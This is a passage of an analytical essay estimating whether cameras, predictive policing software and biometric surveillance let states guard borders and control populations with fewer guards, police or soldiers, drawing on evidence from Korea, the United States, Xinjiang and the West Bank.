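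Guards can still miss intruders that cameras detect. In February 2021 a North Korean man swam round the eastern end of the border and walked south. South Korea's military found that its cameras had picked him up ten times, but guards had missed or dismissed the first eight detections. Old equipment makes such mistakes more likely. The state arms agency, quoted by Janes, said that new thermal cameras installed by December 2024 had reduced weaknesses caused by false alarms and by ageing cameras that detected less. Fewer false alarms should save labour, because guards have to check each one, but the agency did not say how many fewer guards were needed.

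South Korea's army began planning AI surveillance for some eastern outposts and coastal units in 2024 (The Korea Times (2024)), but the defence ministry has only about 1 percent of the graphics processors it needs to run its AI systems, and no centre to house more, according to Asia Business Daily. The ministry also plans to rebuild a guard post that it demolished under a 2018 agreement with North Korea, with a "future-oriented" design (Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs*).

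### Towers and agents on American borders

The United States uses similar sensors, mounted on unarmed towers, to find people who cross its borders without permission. Agents still have to drive out and make the arrests. The White House's 2027 budget request includes $96.6 million to support a network of 890 autonomous towers, 95 of them new, FedScoop reports. Their software is meant to distinguish people from animals, which should reduce wasted trips.

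Towers alone don't increase the rate at which agents catch people, according to several studies cited in Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026). One of them, a RAND study from 2020, found that towers in some places made arrests harder because people took detours to avoid them. A tower in the wrong place can therefore divert people to another stretch of border, where agents have to search without it.

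On the border with Canada, surveillance technology increased between the 2019 and 2024 fiscal years while the number of Border Patrol agents fell by about 6 percent. GAO found that the number of authorised posts had gone up. The Border Patrol wanted more agents but had trouble filling the jobs, so the fall in numbers doesn't show that machines replaced people. Arrests rose over the same period, but this isn't good evidence of higher productivity because more people may have been crossing.

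The agency also can't find enough staff to run the technology. GAO reports that the share of specialist posts for monitoring the surveillance systems that were filled fell too, and was below target. The agency had no plan to close the gap. It does have new money to hire 3,000 more Border Patrol agents, according to Legis1, so it is expanding its workforce and its tower network at the same time.

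## Do cameras and predictive software replace police officers in ordinary cities?

Border guards can treat almost anyone near the fence as a possible intruder, but nearly everyone on a city's cameras is going about ordinary business. Police have to pick out the few people who matter and then send someone to deal with them. Cameras and predictive software are supposed to help with both tasks. Because police work in peacetime, researchers can randomly assign patrols to streets, districts or days, which an army at war can rarely allow. The evidence about cause and effect is therefore better for cities than for front lines and borders.

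### What officers on the street achieve

A machine that replaces police officers has to prevent as much crime as they do. Using data from 242 American cities from 1981 to 2018, Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* that each additional officer prevents about 0.1 homicides. Barnard College, where one of the economists teaches, says that 10 to 17 new officers prevent one homicide a year. Cities may hire officers when crime rises, and their records of police numbers contain errors, so the study used two instrumental-variable designs, a statistical method for isolating the effect of the officers from such problems.

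At 2.3 officers per 1,000 inhabitants, a city of one million has 2,300 officers. Adding 10%, or 230 officers, would prevent about 14 to 23 homicides a year. The new officers would also make between 1,600 and 5,100 more low-level arrests a year, or seven to 22 each. Software can't make those arrests, though the city might not need all of them.

Where officers patrol also matters. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in Philadelphia in which new recruits patrolled 60 crime hotspots on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week. The patrolled hotspots had 23 percent fewer crimes than 60 similar hotspots without the patrols. Covering them takes 4,800 hours a week, which is full-time work for 120 officers walking alone or 240 walking in pairs. Crime returned to its earlier level after the patrols left, so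 the city would have had to continue them to keep the benefit.

### Cameras and the people who watch them

The broadest evidence on cameras is *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), a review of 40 years of research that found a modest but statistically significant fall in crime. The effect was largest and most consistent in car parks, and residential areas also benefited, according to a summary by the US Office of Justice Programs. Car parks probably suit cameras because they have few entrances and someone trying one car door after another stands out.

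Cameras reduced crime more when people actively monitored them and when cities combined them with other measures (Crime and Justice Research Alliance lists both among the review's main findings). A recording can help detectives later, but someone has to be watching live to send an officer during the crime. Cities may also choose live monitoring for the places where they expect it to work best, so the monitoring itself may not explain all of the difference.

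Live monitoring takes a lot of people. An Israeli observer on the Gaza border watched 15 camera views. At that rate, a city with 1,000 cameras needs 67 people watching at any moment and about 330 to staff the room around the clock. That is equal to a seventh of the 2,300 police officers in a city of one million.

Software could take over much of this work. Its effect on crime was still unknown in 2019. The Victorian Government in Australia noted in its summary of the review that nobody had yet tested the new technologies for improving monitoring. These technologies have since spread widely. The Nation reports that one American company, Flock Safety, operates 80,000 AI-powered cameras in 6,000 communities, an average of about 13 in each. Its best-known product reads number plates. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition to look for suspects, according to Tech Policy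 Press.

Few towns would have paid people to record and look up every passing number plate. Most number-plate cameras therefore add new surveillance and replace few workers.

Suppose a city has 1,000 cameras and keeps 67 observers on duty around the clock to watch them, which takes about 1,600 hours of work a day. If software watches instead and each camera raises one alert a day, checking the alerts at two minutes each would take staff about 33 hours, or 98 percent less. If one alert in 20 then keeps two officers busy for half an hour, responding would take another 50 officer-hours a day. Better software could further reduce the hours spent checking, but it would reduce the hours spent responding only if some of those trips were unnecessary. In a city where nobody had watched the cameras before, all 83 hours would be new work.

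### Telling patrols where to go

Predictive policing uses software to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. It could save labour by helping police send a small number of officers to the right places. The main tests differ in whether they varied the software, the patrols or neither.

| Place | What the test compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | maps from software and from human analysts, with similar patrols | software's map captured about twice as much crime |
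| Shreveport, Louisiana | predictive maps and ordinary crime maps, with extra patrols for both | no significant difference in crime |
| Philadelphia | extra patrols in predicted areas and normal policing | 31% less property crime with marked cars, but not statistically significant |
| Chicago | people on a list of those at risk and similar people not on it | no change in the risk of being shot |
| Plainfield, New Jersey | predictions and later crime reports, with no patrols based on them | under 0.5% of predictions matched a crime |

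The software in Los Angeles treats crimes a little like earthquakes, which are often followed by aftershocks. It divides the city into squares 150 metres wide and estimates the rate of crime in each one:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-term crime rate, based on the past 365 days. Each earlier crime, at time tᵢ, adds a risk that fades at rate ω, and θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off. Every morning the software ranks the squares and puts the top 20 on a map.

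Mohler and colleagues ran the trial in three police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Every day the software and an analyst each picked squares, and a random draw decided whose map the officers received. The officers didn't know there were two kinds of map. In one division, the researchers checked how much crime fell in each map's squares on days when officers were using the other map. The software's squares contained 4.7 percent of the crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1 percent.

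The effect on crime is less certain. Every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the software's squares prevented about one crime, which at average patrol levels meant 7.4 percent less crime than with no patrols there. Patrols in the analysts' squares prevented about half as many crimes, and that estimate was not statistically significant. But the difference between the two estimates, about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, is smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.7. The trial is therefore good evidence that the software forecasts crime better than the analysts, but weak evidence that better forecasts made the patrols more effective. Two of the seven researchers had also founded PredPol, the company that sold the software, and three others sat on its advisory board. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, counts these ties against the result.

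If the software really doubled the effect of patrols, it would save each division about 80 patrol hours a week, or two full-time posts for officers who patrol alone. The saving in analysts' time is smaller but more certain. A Los Angeles analyst spent 1.5 to 2 hours a day studying crime reports before choosing the squares, so automating the job saves roughly a third of a post per division.

A simple map of the past year's crimes might have worked nearly as well as the software. In the same division, 97 percent of the software's squares were unchanged the next day and 62 percent a month later. The analyst followed the latest crimes and kept only 27 percent of squares from one day to the next. Much of the software's advantage may have come from leaving patrols where crime was persistently high, and the simple map would also show those places.

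The Shreveport trial supports that suspicion. In 2012, three districts there used a predictive model and three others used ordinary maps of recent crimes. RAND found no statistically significant difference in property crime between the two groups, but a trial with only six districts could have missed a moderate effect. The predicted hotspots changed so little that the police soon updated the forecasts monthly instead of weekly.

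Two of the Shreveport districts had 35 percent less property crime than their comparison districts in the first four months, when officers worked the most hours. The department then cut the hours sharply, and the advantage disappeared. The patrols seem to have mattered more than the maps, but RAND warns that the two districts also used their own tactics, so the cause is unclear. The districts with predictive maps spent 6 to 10 percent less on these operations, but that is a saving only if both groups would otherwise have spent the same, which RAND couldn't test.

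Philadelphia tested the patrols more directly in 2015. Software picked three small areas in each police district for every eight-hour shift. Some districts assigned a marked car to these areas, some assigned an unmarked car, and some only told officers about them at the start of the shift. Neither telling officers nor using unmarked cars made much difference. Marked cars may have cut property crime by 31 percent, but crimes were so rare in such small areas that chance could explain the result.

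Even if the 31 percent reduction is real, it took many hours of patrol to achieve. A typical district without the patrols had about 14 property crimes in the predicted areas over the 90 shifts. Preventing 31 percent of them means about four fewer crimes for 720 hours of driving, or one per 170 hours. Los Angeles prevented one per 17 hours, though that figure counts crimes prevented anywhere in the division. Philadelphia hired nobody for the trial and took most of the trial's officers and all its marked cars from general duties, so other work may have had to wait.

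### Wrong places and long lists

The poor result in Plainfield comes from The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). Journalists compared 23,631 predictions from PredPol's software with crime reports from 2018, and fewer than 100 matched. The police said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols, so the comparison tested only the accuracy of the forecasts. Most predictions were bound to be wrong because the software made about 80 a day for a town that never had more than 22 reported crimes of any type in a day.

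The Los Angeles forecasts look much the same when measured this way. In the division where 4.7 percent of crimes fell inside the predicted squares, the software marked 40 squares a day. Its forecasts there were much better than chance, but an officer who spent every shift in a predicted square would have been present for a crime only about once in 100 shifts, compared with less than once in 236 in Plainfield. Such forecasts can help a department decide where to patrol, but they are far too imprecise for it to patrol only when a crime is about to happen.

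None of the 37 other police departments that The Markup asked could name an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction. Arrests are a somewhat unfair test, because the company said that the officers' presence would deter crime, but the result does mean that the software gave detectives little help.

In 2013 Chicago police tried to predict who would be killed, rather than where crime would happen, and gave local commanders a list of 426 people at high risk. The main criterion was having been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a person. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because some officers used the list to look for suspects.

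The list could not prevent anything until someone acted on it, and commanders received no practical direction. Most told officers to visit the people on the list or talk to any they happened to see. More than two thirds of the commanders' presentations at the department's crime meetings didn't mention the list.

A better plan would still have needed many people to carry it out. Only about 65 of the 405 people killed in Chicago the following year (16 percent) had a recorded link to an earlier homicide victim, but so did more than 17,700 people in the police database. To reach all 65, the police would have had to work with about 270 people for every victim, and they would still have missed the other 84 percent of the victims.

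### Do police forces shrink afterwards?

The most direct evidence on staffing comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, linked almost 3 million government contracts to news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats. After unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, the local police bought more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the next quarter. Police agencies that bought more of the software later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. The software seems to have replaced some officers and moved others from street patrols to desk work.

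The effect on police numbers is probably small. The average prefecture in the study hired 59 police a year. China has about 4 million people per prefecture, so even a complete stop to hiring would lower the force ratio by only about 0.015 per 1,000 inhabitants each year. The hiring figures also exclude contractors who install and repair the cameras. And a local government that had just spent its budget on cameras might hire fewer officers whether or not it still needed them.

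Surveillance could also save labour by preventing protests that police would otherwise have to break up. Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, quotes researchers as saying that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of facial-recognition software on unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Instead, they looked at weather that makes protests more likely, and found that it had less effect in prefectures whose police had already bought a lot of the software. Software bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. This is good evidence that police surveillance discourages protest, though the prefectures with more of it may also have had better-organised police.

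American police departments have two newer ways to save officers' time, both of which move some police work indoors. At a real-time crime centre, staff combine camera feeds and emergency calls to tell officers what to expect before they arrive. Some departments also send a drone ahead to look at the scene, and Flock is launching its own surveillance drone.

A drone saves labour when it shows that no officer needs to attend a call. If a remote pilot spends ten minutes on a call that would keep two officers busy for half an hour, each cancelled trip saves 60 minutes of officers' time. The department saves time overall if the drone lets it cancel more than one trip in six, not counting repairs. That seems achievable for false alarms and minor complaints, but officers still have to attend fights because a drone can't separate people.

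### When residents don't cooperate

Police in ordinary cities get much of their information from residents. Predictive software learns from crime reports, and even in the United States victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes in 2022. People who distrust the police may report even less. The Markup cites a New York study which found that greater police use of force in a neighbourhood led residents to call the city's non-emergency helpline less. In an occupied city, where reporting a crime could look like collaboration, the software's maps might mostly show where people were still willing to talk to the police.

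Cameras depend less on residents' goodwill, which may be why surveillance could discourage protest in China. But the prefectures there already had police who could arrest a protester once the software identified him. Residents who weren't afraid of arrest could also break the cameras, and repair crews would then need guards.

Responding to alerts would also take more manpower. In the example with 1,000 cameras, pairs of officers spent 50 person-hours a day answering alerts. If each trip needed a squad of ten in case of an ambush, the same alerts would take 250 person-hours a day, while the software would save no more watching time than before.

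## Did mass surveillance in Xinjiang need fewer police or more?

China has used cameras, software and police together on an unwilling population more thoroughly than any other state. Xinjiang, a region in its far west, had about 23.6 million people in 2015, more than half of them Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim Turkic peoples. From 2016 the authorities covered the region with checkpoints and sensors and sent up to a million people to camps for political indoctrination. Human Rights Watch, in *China* (2026), describes a decade of repression that amounts to crimes against humanity.

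The Chinese government says it is fighting terrorism, separatism and religious extremism. Uyghur militants had carried out deadly attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. A 2019 government white paper says the authorities had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in five years. Officials call the camps training centres, say they closed them in 2019, and describe their goal as integrating the Uyghurs. There have been few reports of attacks in recent years, but the last major one that researchers know of happened in September 2015, almost a year before the build-up, so the new system can't fully explain the decline.

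### From an alert to a visit

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a database that collects information about Xinjiang's residents and alerts officials to those it classes as suspicious. The fullest description of how officials use it comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the police app that connects to the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it. They couldn't log in, so the study shows the tasks the app assigns to officers but not how often it assigns them.

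Some of the data comes from machines. Cameras and checkpoints record faces and identity cards, other sensors log passing phones, and petrol stations record who fills up which car. People enter much of the rest by hand. The app prompts officials to ask residents for details ranging from their blood type to their bank account, and to check their phones for 51 suspicious tools, including WhatsApp.

The platform then looks for anything unusual, often using simple rules. For example, if the person buying petrol isn't the car's registered owner, it sends an official to find out why. The same happens when a household uses an unusual amount of electricity. The official questions the resident, picks an explanation from a menu (such as new appliances or renovation) and reports whether the police should investigate further. One alert can lead to others, because the platform also flags the relatives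 of people who have gone abroad or recently got a new phone number.

At checkpoints, guards respond to alarms immediately. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student at an American university, scanned her identity card and face at the entrance to a shopping mall in 2019. An alarm sounded and the guards pulled her aside.

According to the leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14*, published in the China Cables (2019), the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, or about one in 400 residents. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", placed 706 in criminal detention and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They couldn't detain another 5,508 for the time being.

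If each check took two officers three hours, that week's alerts required about 146,000 hours of work, or about 3,700 people working full time for the week. Detention probably took far more labor. With one member of staff for every ten detainees, the 16,389 people detained that week would need about 1,600 guards, teachers and cooks for as long as they were held. At the same ratio, a million detainees would need 100,000 staff.

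The alerts also contained many errors. Some of the people flagged had moved away or died, and others were using someone else's papers. The bulletin treats these cases as especially dangerous and orders police, village work teams and groups of neighbours to visit the households and find out more.

The platform saved labour when it searched large datasets. The China Cables' *IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019) reports that the platform screened about 1.87 million Uyghur users of a file-sharing app and picked out, among others, 3,925 "unauthorized imams". At ten minutes per user, doing this by hand would have taken one person more than 150 years. But without the software, the police would probably never have tried to screen so many people, and they would have had fewer suspects to deal with.

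### Counting police from job adverts

Xinjiang doesn't publish how many police it has. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher, and James Leibold, a political scientist in Australia, estimated the number from government job adverts, which have been online since 2006. They gathered the adverts from hundreds of regional websites (Zenz and Leibold 2017, *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State*).

Recruitment surged after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. In the 12 months to July 2017 the authorities advertised 90,866 security jobs, nearly twelve times as many as in 2009, the year of deadly riots in Urumqi, according to China Brief's *Chen Quanguo*, also by Zenz and Leibold. About 95 percent were for assistant police, who have less training and can't make arrests. Most of the jobs were at some 7,500 new "convenience police stations", small posts that stood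 300 to 500 metres apart in dense city centres. At about 12 assistants each, these stations alone needed 90,000 people.

An advert isn't an officer, so the two researchers had to make several assumptions. Zenz (2018), in *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*, sets out the calculation:

1. Xinjiang had about 21,480 police in 2007, assuming three quarters of the national average per inhabitant.
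2. The authorities advertised about 140,000 police jobs from 2008 to August 2017 and filled 75 percent of them, which adds 105,029.
3. Three percent of the force left each year through retirement, death and other causes, which reduces the total to 112,886.

That is 478 police per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with an estimated 212 for China as a whole. The national figure may be slightly too high, because it is based on 2.625 million police, which is about 190 per 100,000.

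Estimates of the number of police in Xinjiang depend most on the share of jobs filled. In a sample of 12 recruitment drives for assistant police in 2017, the authorities filled 63 percent of the posts on average, while some earlier drives reached 90 percent. If the overall share was 60 percent, Xinjiang had about 400 police per 100,000 inhabitants. If it was 90 percent, Xinjiang had about 560. Even the lower figure is almost twice the national one.

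The estimate also leaves out several forces. The largest is the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that patrols, runs checkpoints and puts down unrest. Zenz cites figures for its strength in Xinjiang ranging from 70,000 to 200,000. The estimate also excludes the state security ministry's agents. Sources disagree about whether it covers the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that runs farms, factories and its own police. China Brief's count of adverts includes the Corps, but Carrdus (2023), in *Policing East Turkistan*, an explainer for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, says the figure of 478 doesn't cover its police.

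Many of the new police were Uyghurs. In three recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture, in the south, 83 percent of those hired were Uyghurs, though the sample isn't representative. Assistant police needed no degree and earned an average of 4,700 yuan a month, which was high pay for a poor region. Some joined because they hoped it would protect them from persecution, and officers who tried to resign were reportedly threatened with being sent to a camp. Zenz and Leibold argue in *Securitizing Xinjiang* (2019) that the jobs were themselves a way of keeping the region stable. If so, the authorities may have hired more police than the surveillance required.

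### Officials who came to stay

Civilians did much of the surveillance. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials and employees of state companies to visit and monitor residents, often in village work teams. From 2016, under a second programme called "Becoming Family", officials regularly stayed in Muslim families' homes. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse. The visitors asked about religion and relatives abroad and entered the answers into apps.

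Cities had their own networks. Urumqi was divided into 6,281 small zones, and an estimated 86,000 police, assistants and volunteers helped to watch them, more than 20 for every 1,000 residents. The city also had 160,000 cameras but only 1,000 people to monitor them around the clock. It would have needed about 53,000 to watch every camera around the clock at the Gaza border's rate of 15 views per observer. Software may have watched some of the other cameras, and the police probably looked at many recordings only when needed. Either way, monitoring cameras took far fewer people than walking the streets and knocking on doors.

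### Comparison with 20 per 1,000

The table converts these totals to force ratios for comparison with the old benchmark of 20 per 1,000.

| Who counts, Xinjiang, 2017 | People | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Police and assistant police | 113,000 | 4.8 |
| The same, plus 70,000 armed police | 183,000 | 7.7 |
| The same, plus 200,000 armed police | 313,000 | 13.3 |
| The same, plus 200,000 visiting officials | 513,000 | 21.7 |

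The last row is probably too high, because the 200,000 officials may not all have served at the same time. They also don't belong in a normal force ratio, which counts only soldiers and police. But leaving them out would make the system look much less labour-intensive than it was.

Police and armed police alone numbered between 7.7 and 13.3 per 1,000 people, well below the 20 that Britain used in Malaya and Northern Ireland. Technology may have saved labour, but Xinjiang was also an easier case in some ways. China had governed it for decades and faced occasional attacks rather than a guerrilla army. Its forces also had far less need to control the region's large Han Chinese population than the Uyghurs. If all the police and armed police had been assigned only to the 13 million Turkic Muslims, there would have been between 14 and 24 for every 1,000 of them.

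East Germany watched its people closely without modern computers. Zenz counts 73,000 regular police and 22,500 internal security troops there in 1989, and the Stasi, the secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff. Together they amounted to 11.6 per 1,000 inhabitants, within the range for Xinjiang. The comparison is inexact because Xinjiang's figure excludes state security agents, while East Germany's includes Stasi staff who spied abroad and excludes the Stasi's many informers. Xinjiang's technology therefore did not obviously reduce staffing, but the authorities collected far more data on each person and detained a much larger share of the population.

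### Did surveillance create the work?

This evidence may mean that surveillance increased the need for police, because someone had to deal with every alert. The timing fits this explanation, as spending on domestic security rose by 92 percent between 2016 and 2017, and by 167 percent in a sample of minority areas, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang's Re-Education and Securitization Campaign*. So Xinjiang was buying equipment and hiring police at the same time, whereas Beraja and colleagues found that police elsewhere in China hired fewer people after buying facial-recognition software.

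Officials also felt the strain, and one wrote that colleagues had worked so hard on the tasks the platform required that their eyes were red. Human Rights Watch doubted in 2019 that the authorities could keep up so many labour-intensive checks, though it expected them to automate some of the data collection.

But the amount of police work also depended on policy. Party leaders chose to treat ordinary behaviour as suspicious and told officials to detain everyone who "ought to be taken". With narrower rules, the same platform would have produced far fewer alerts. Chen had also built a dense network of police stations in Tibet before he came to Xinjiang, so he would probably have hired many police even without the IJOP.

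The other reading is that the large build-up was needed only at first. Once the state had registered everyone, detained those it distrusted and frightened the rest, it could control the region with fewer police. One man told Human Rights Watch that he stayed at home for weeks after checkpoint alarms twice went off as he passed. Fear reduces the work of the police because people who stay at home don't set off alarms.

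### What has changed since 2019

By 2021 the police were less visible. That October, an Associated Press reporter who had made two trips to Xinjiang wrote that many checkpoints, police stations and surveillance cameras were gone. But the change wasn't uniform. *In China's new Xinjiang* (Cadell and Peter, 2021) reported signs of heavy security around tourist sites in Kashgar the same year.

Later visitors saw even fewer controls. A traveller interviewed in Global Voices' *How China is trying to turn Xinjiang from concentration camp into tourist paradise* (2024) met checkpoints between cities and face scanners in parks in 2019, but saw neither in 2023. In Yarkant, where he hadn't been allowed out of the railway station in 2019, police now registered him and let him in. Fair Observer's *Cultural Genocide* reports seeing no checkpoints during a week in four cities. The article is sympathetic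 to the Chinese government's case, but on this point it matches the accounts of the government's critics.

These accounts are good evidence that checkpoints became rarer on the routes foreigners take, but much weaker evidence about the countryside, where the Associated Press found control even tighter. In one village, an official interrupted the reporter's conversation after a single question and told residents to say they knew nothing.

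Some of the work also became less visible. The Associated Press reported that permanent detention facilities had replaced makeshift camps. In 2023, journalists from the news agency AFP found ten suspected detention sites that seemed to be operating and five that were no longer in use, VOA reports. The permanent facilities need guards for years, and some former checkpoint staff may now work there. Police in other regions have extra work too. Uyghurs living outside Xinjiang have to register with the local police and report to an officer regularly, according to Daily Sabah's *China relaxes grip on Uyghurs in Xinjiang, seeks tourism boost*.

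The state also kept investing in surveillance. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) finds that police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment in Xinjiang and three other regions, and that they are acquiring AI systems that identify people by their faces and other physical traits. The study draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to Tatlow and Feng (2026) in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*. In 2022, Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang spent on average more than three times as much per person on internal security as the rest of China, up from 2.8 times in 2012. That average doesn't show spending in Xinjiang alone, and the money pays for equipment as well as staff.

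A recent headcount is missing. When Carrdus mapped the region's forces in December 2023, he still relied on the estimate for 2017. He said police and neighbourhood staff still entered data by hand, but couldn't say whether their numbers had risen or fallen.

By the same method, based on job adverts, Xinjiang had roughly 50,000 police just before Chen arrived, or about 2 per 1,000 inhabitants. For surveillance to have reduced police numbers overall, the region would have had to cut more than half of its 2017 force. Checkpoint closures could account for a large part of such a cut if the staff left the police, but they may have moved to other duties. China still seems to consider local police necessary. Carrdus cites a three-year programme from the public security ministry to put a police station in every Chinese village and urban zone by the end of 2025.

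## Does surveillance technology let Israel control the West Bank and Gaza with fewer soldiers?

Israel also uses cameras, databases and armed patrols to control people who reject its rule, but it relies mainly on soldiers. It captured the West Bank in the 1967 war, and about 3 million Palestinians and 503,000 Israeli settlers live there now. Most governments consider the settlements illegal. The Palestinian Authority, which has limited powers of self-government, polices the main Palestinian cities, though Israeli troops often raid them. *Algorithmic State Violence*, by the anthropologist Sophia Goodfriend, says Israeli generals promise that surveillance will give the army total control with few soldiers on the ground. Troop numbers are a fairly direct test of that promise.

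### From a face to an order

The Israeli army's Wolf Pack database holds a profile of virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank. Former soldiers told The Washington Post (2021) that a profile includes photographs, family history, education and a security rating. Patrols use a smaller version through a phone app called Blue Wolf. A soldier photographs someone's face or scans an identity card. If the app finds a match, it shows red to arrest the person, yellow to detain them or green to let them go.

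Red Wolf does a similar job at checkpoints in Hebron, where about 800 settlers live among 33,000 Palestinians in the part of the city under Israeli control. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes the system using residents' accounts and soldiers' testimony to Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli veterans who oppose the occupation. When a Palestinian enters the checkpoint, cameras photograph their face and the software compares it with its records. A soldier sees the result on a screen, sometimes before the person has shown any papers. People with permission to pass can go on to the exit turnstile, unless the army wants to question or arrest them. If a face isn't in the records, a soldier can link it to an identity card, and after enough visits the software recognises the person automatically.

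Settlers use other roads that bypass these checkpoints. Amnesty International considers the system part of a regime of apartheid, which Israel denies. The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians* quotes the army as saying it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations".

Between the checkpoints, soldiers monitor the streets through a network of cameras and radars called Hebron Smart City. The army says the network lets them respond faster and at lower cost, but it can also send them out unnecessarily. One resident told The Washington Post that after his six-year-old daughter dropped a teaspoon from the roof, soldiers soon came to say he would be cited for throwing stones.

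### Minutes saved and photographs taken

The clearest saving is in identity checks. The Blue Wolf app gives soldiers a result almost instantly. Before the app, a patrol had to call an operations room, which asked the brigade, which asked the office that held the records. Goodfriend reports that this took 20 to 30 minutes, while the soldiers guarded whoever they had stopped. For a patrol of four, a 25-minute wait used 100 minutes of soldiers' time.

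But soldiers had to build the database first. One told The Washington Post that his unit was expected to take at least 1,500 photographs a week, and that units competed for prizes such as a night off. If each photograph kept a patrol of four busy for three minutes, 1,500 of them took 300 hours of soldiers' time, as much as the app saves on 180 checks. As the database fills up, the time spent taking photographs should fall relative to the time the app saves, since most people need to be registered only once.

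The patrols would have been on the streets anyway, so neither figure shows that the army needed more or fewer soldiers. Commanders also wanted the photography to demonstrate the army's presence. And a checkpoint needs enough soldiers to defend it, however quickly it checks people.

The generals also promised less friction between soldiers and residents. Dany Tirza, a retired general who now sells biometric surveillance, told Goodfriend that the aim was "to find the right people, and leave everyone else alone". Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist in Hebron, told her that collecting the data caused more friction, and described soldiers holding minors for hours for supposedly refusing to be photographed. His account fits the soldiers' testimony about quotas, at least for the years when they were filling the database.

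Even very dense surveillance hasn't replaced soldiers in Hebron. Goodfriend writes that hundreds of soldiers guard the settlers there and that the number of soldiers has risen steadily since 1990. If "hundreds" means 300 to 700, the Israeli-controlled part of the city has 9 to 21 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants. This doesn't prove that cameras create a need for soldiers, because the army puts both where settlers and Palestinians live closest together. The IDF's *The Chief of the General Staff in the Central Command* (2026) reports that the army still needed an operation lasting several days in the Hebron area in January 2026.

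### Counting battalions

Israel doesn't usually publish the number of soldiers in the West Bank, but officers tell journalists how many battalions are there. The table assumes 375 to 600 soldiers per battalion. It uses today's population of 3.5 million, except for the Second Intifada (the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005), when about 2.5 million people lived there.

| Time | Battalions | Soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants |
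|---|---|---|
| Second Intifada | about 80 | 12 to 19 |
| End of 2021 | 13 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| 2022 | 25 | 2.7 to 4.3 |
| 7 October 2023 | 21 or 22 | 2.3 to 3.8 |
| During the Gaza war | about 20 | 2.1 to 3.4 |
| January 2026 | 23 | 2.5 to 3.9 |
| July 2026 | 26 | 2.8 to 4.5 |

Ynetnews' *West Bank settlements doubled during war as IDF expands forces, builds outposts* gives the figures for the uprising and January 2026, and Ben Yishai's *IDF readiness for war compromised by West Bank tension* gives those for 2021 and 2022. *The West Bank occupation outweighed Israel’s defense of the Gaza border* (Benn, 2024) gives the number on the day of the Hamas attack. Israel National News puts the wartime force at about 20 battalions, mostly reserve battalions or units other than regular infantry and armour, and The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports the figure of 26.

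Sources disagree about how many battalions were normal before October 2023. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported in August that there were normally around 11, rising at times to between 15 and 20, and that the new force would be more than double the usual number. The lower figure fits the quiet years up to 2021. But 26 battalions is only about a fifth more than the force in place on 7 October.

The army cut its force by more than four fifths between the uprising and 2021, but surveillance was probably not the main reason. The uprising had ended, Israel had built a barrier along much of the West Bank's edge, and the Palestinian Authority's police were cooperating with the army. Blue Wolf came into use only around 2020. The number of battalions then almost doubled in a year, even though soldiers had the new tools.

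Violence explains that increase much better than technology does. *The Protection of the Traffic Routes in Judea and Samaria* (State Comptroller of Israel, 2024) reports that shooting attacks rose from 41 in 2021 to 167 in 2022. Without surveillance, the army might have needed even more battalions. The comptroller found that the "Smart Region" programme, which combines information from many sources, made the brigades that used it more effective.

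The same audit found that, despite the programme, on selected dates in 2022 and 2023 three brigades failed to carry out between 14 and 57 percent of their planned defence tasks, such as patrols, ambushes, observation posts and temporary checkpoints. The division had only about 80 percent of the drivers it needed. Some equipment waited a long time for repairs by private companies, and at one junction a device was still out of order when a shooting took place.

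### How rough is the ratio?

Even the highest current estimate, 4.5 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, is less than a quarter of the old benchmark of 20, but it excludes police. Israel's police district in the West Bank has 1,174 officers, which adds 0.3. The Palestinian Authority has perhaps 30,000 security personnel there, and including them raises the total to between 12 and 13. How fully to count them depends on how much they cooperate with Israel, which varies. The total still excludes Israel's paramilitary Border Police, special forces, intelligence staff and armed settlers.

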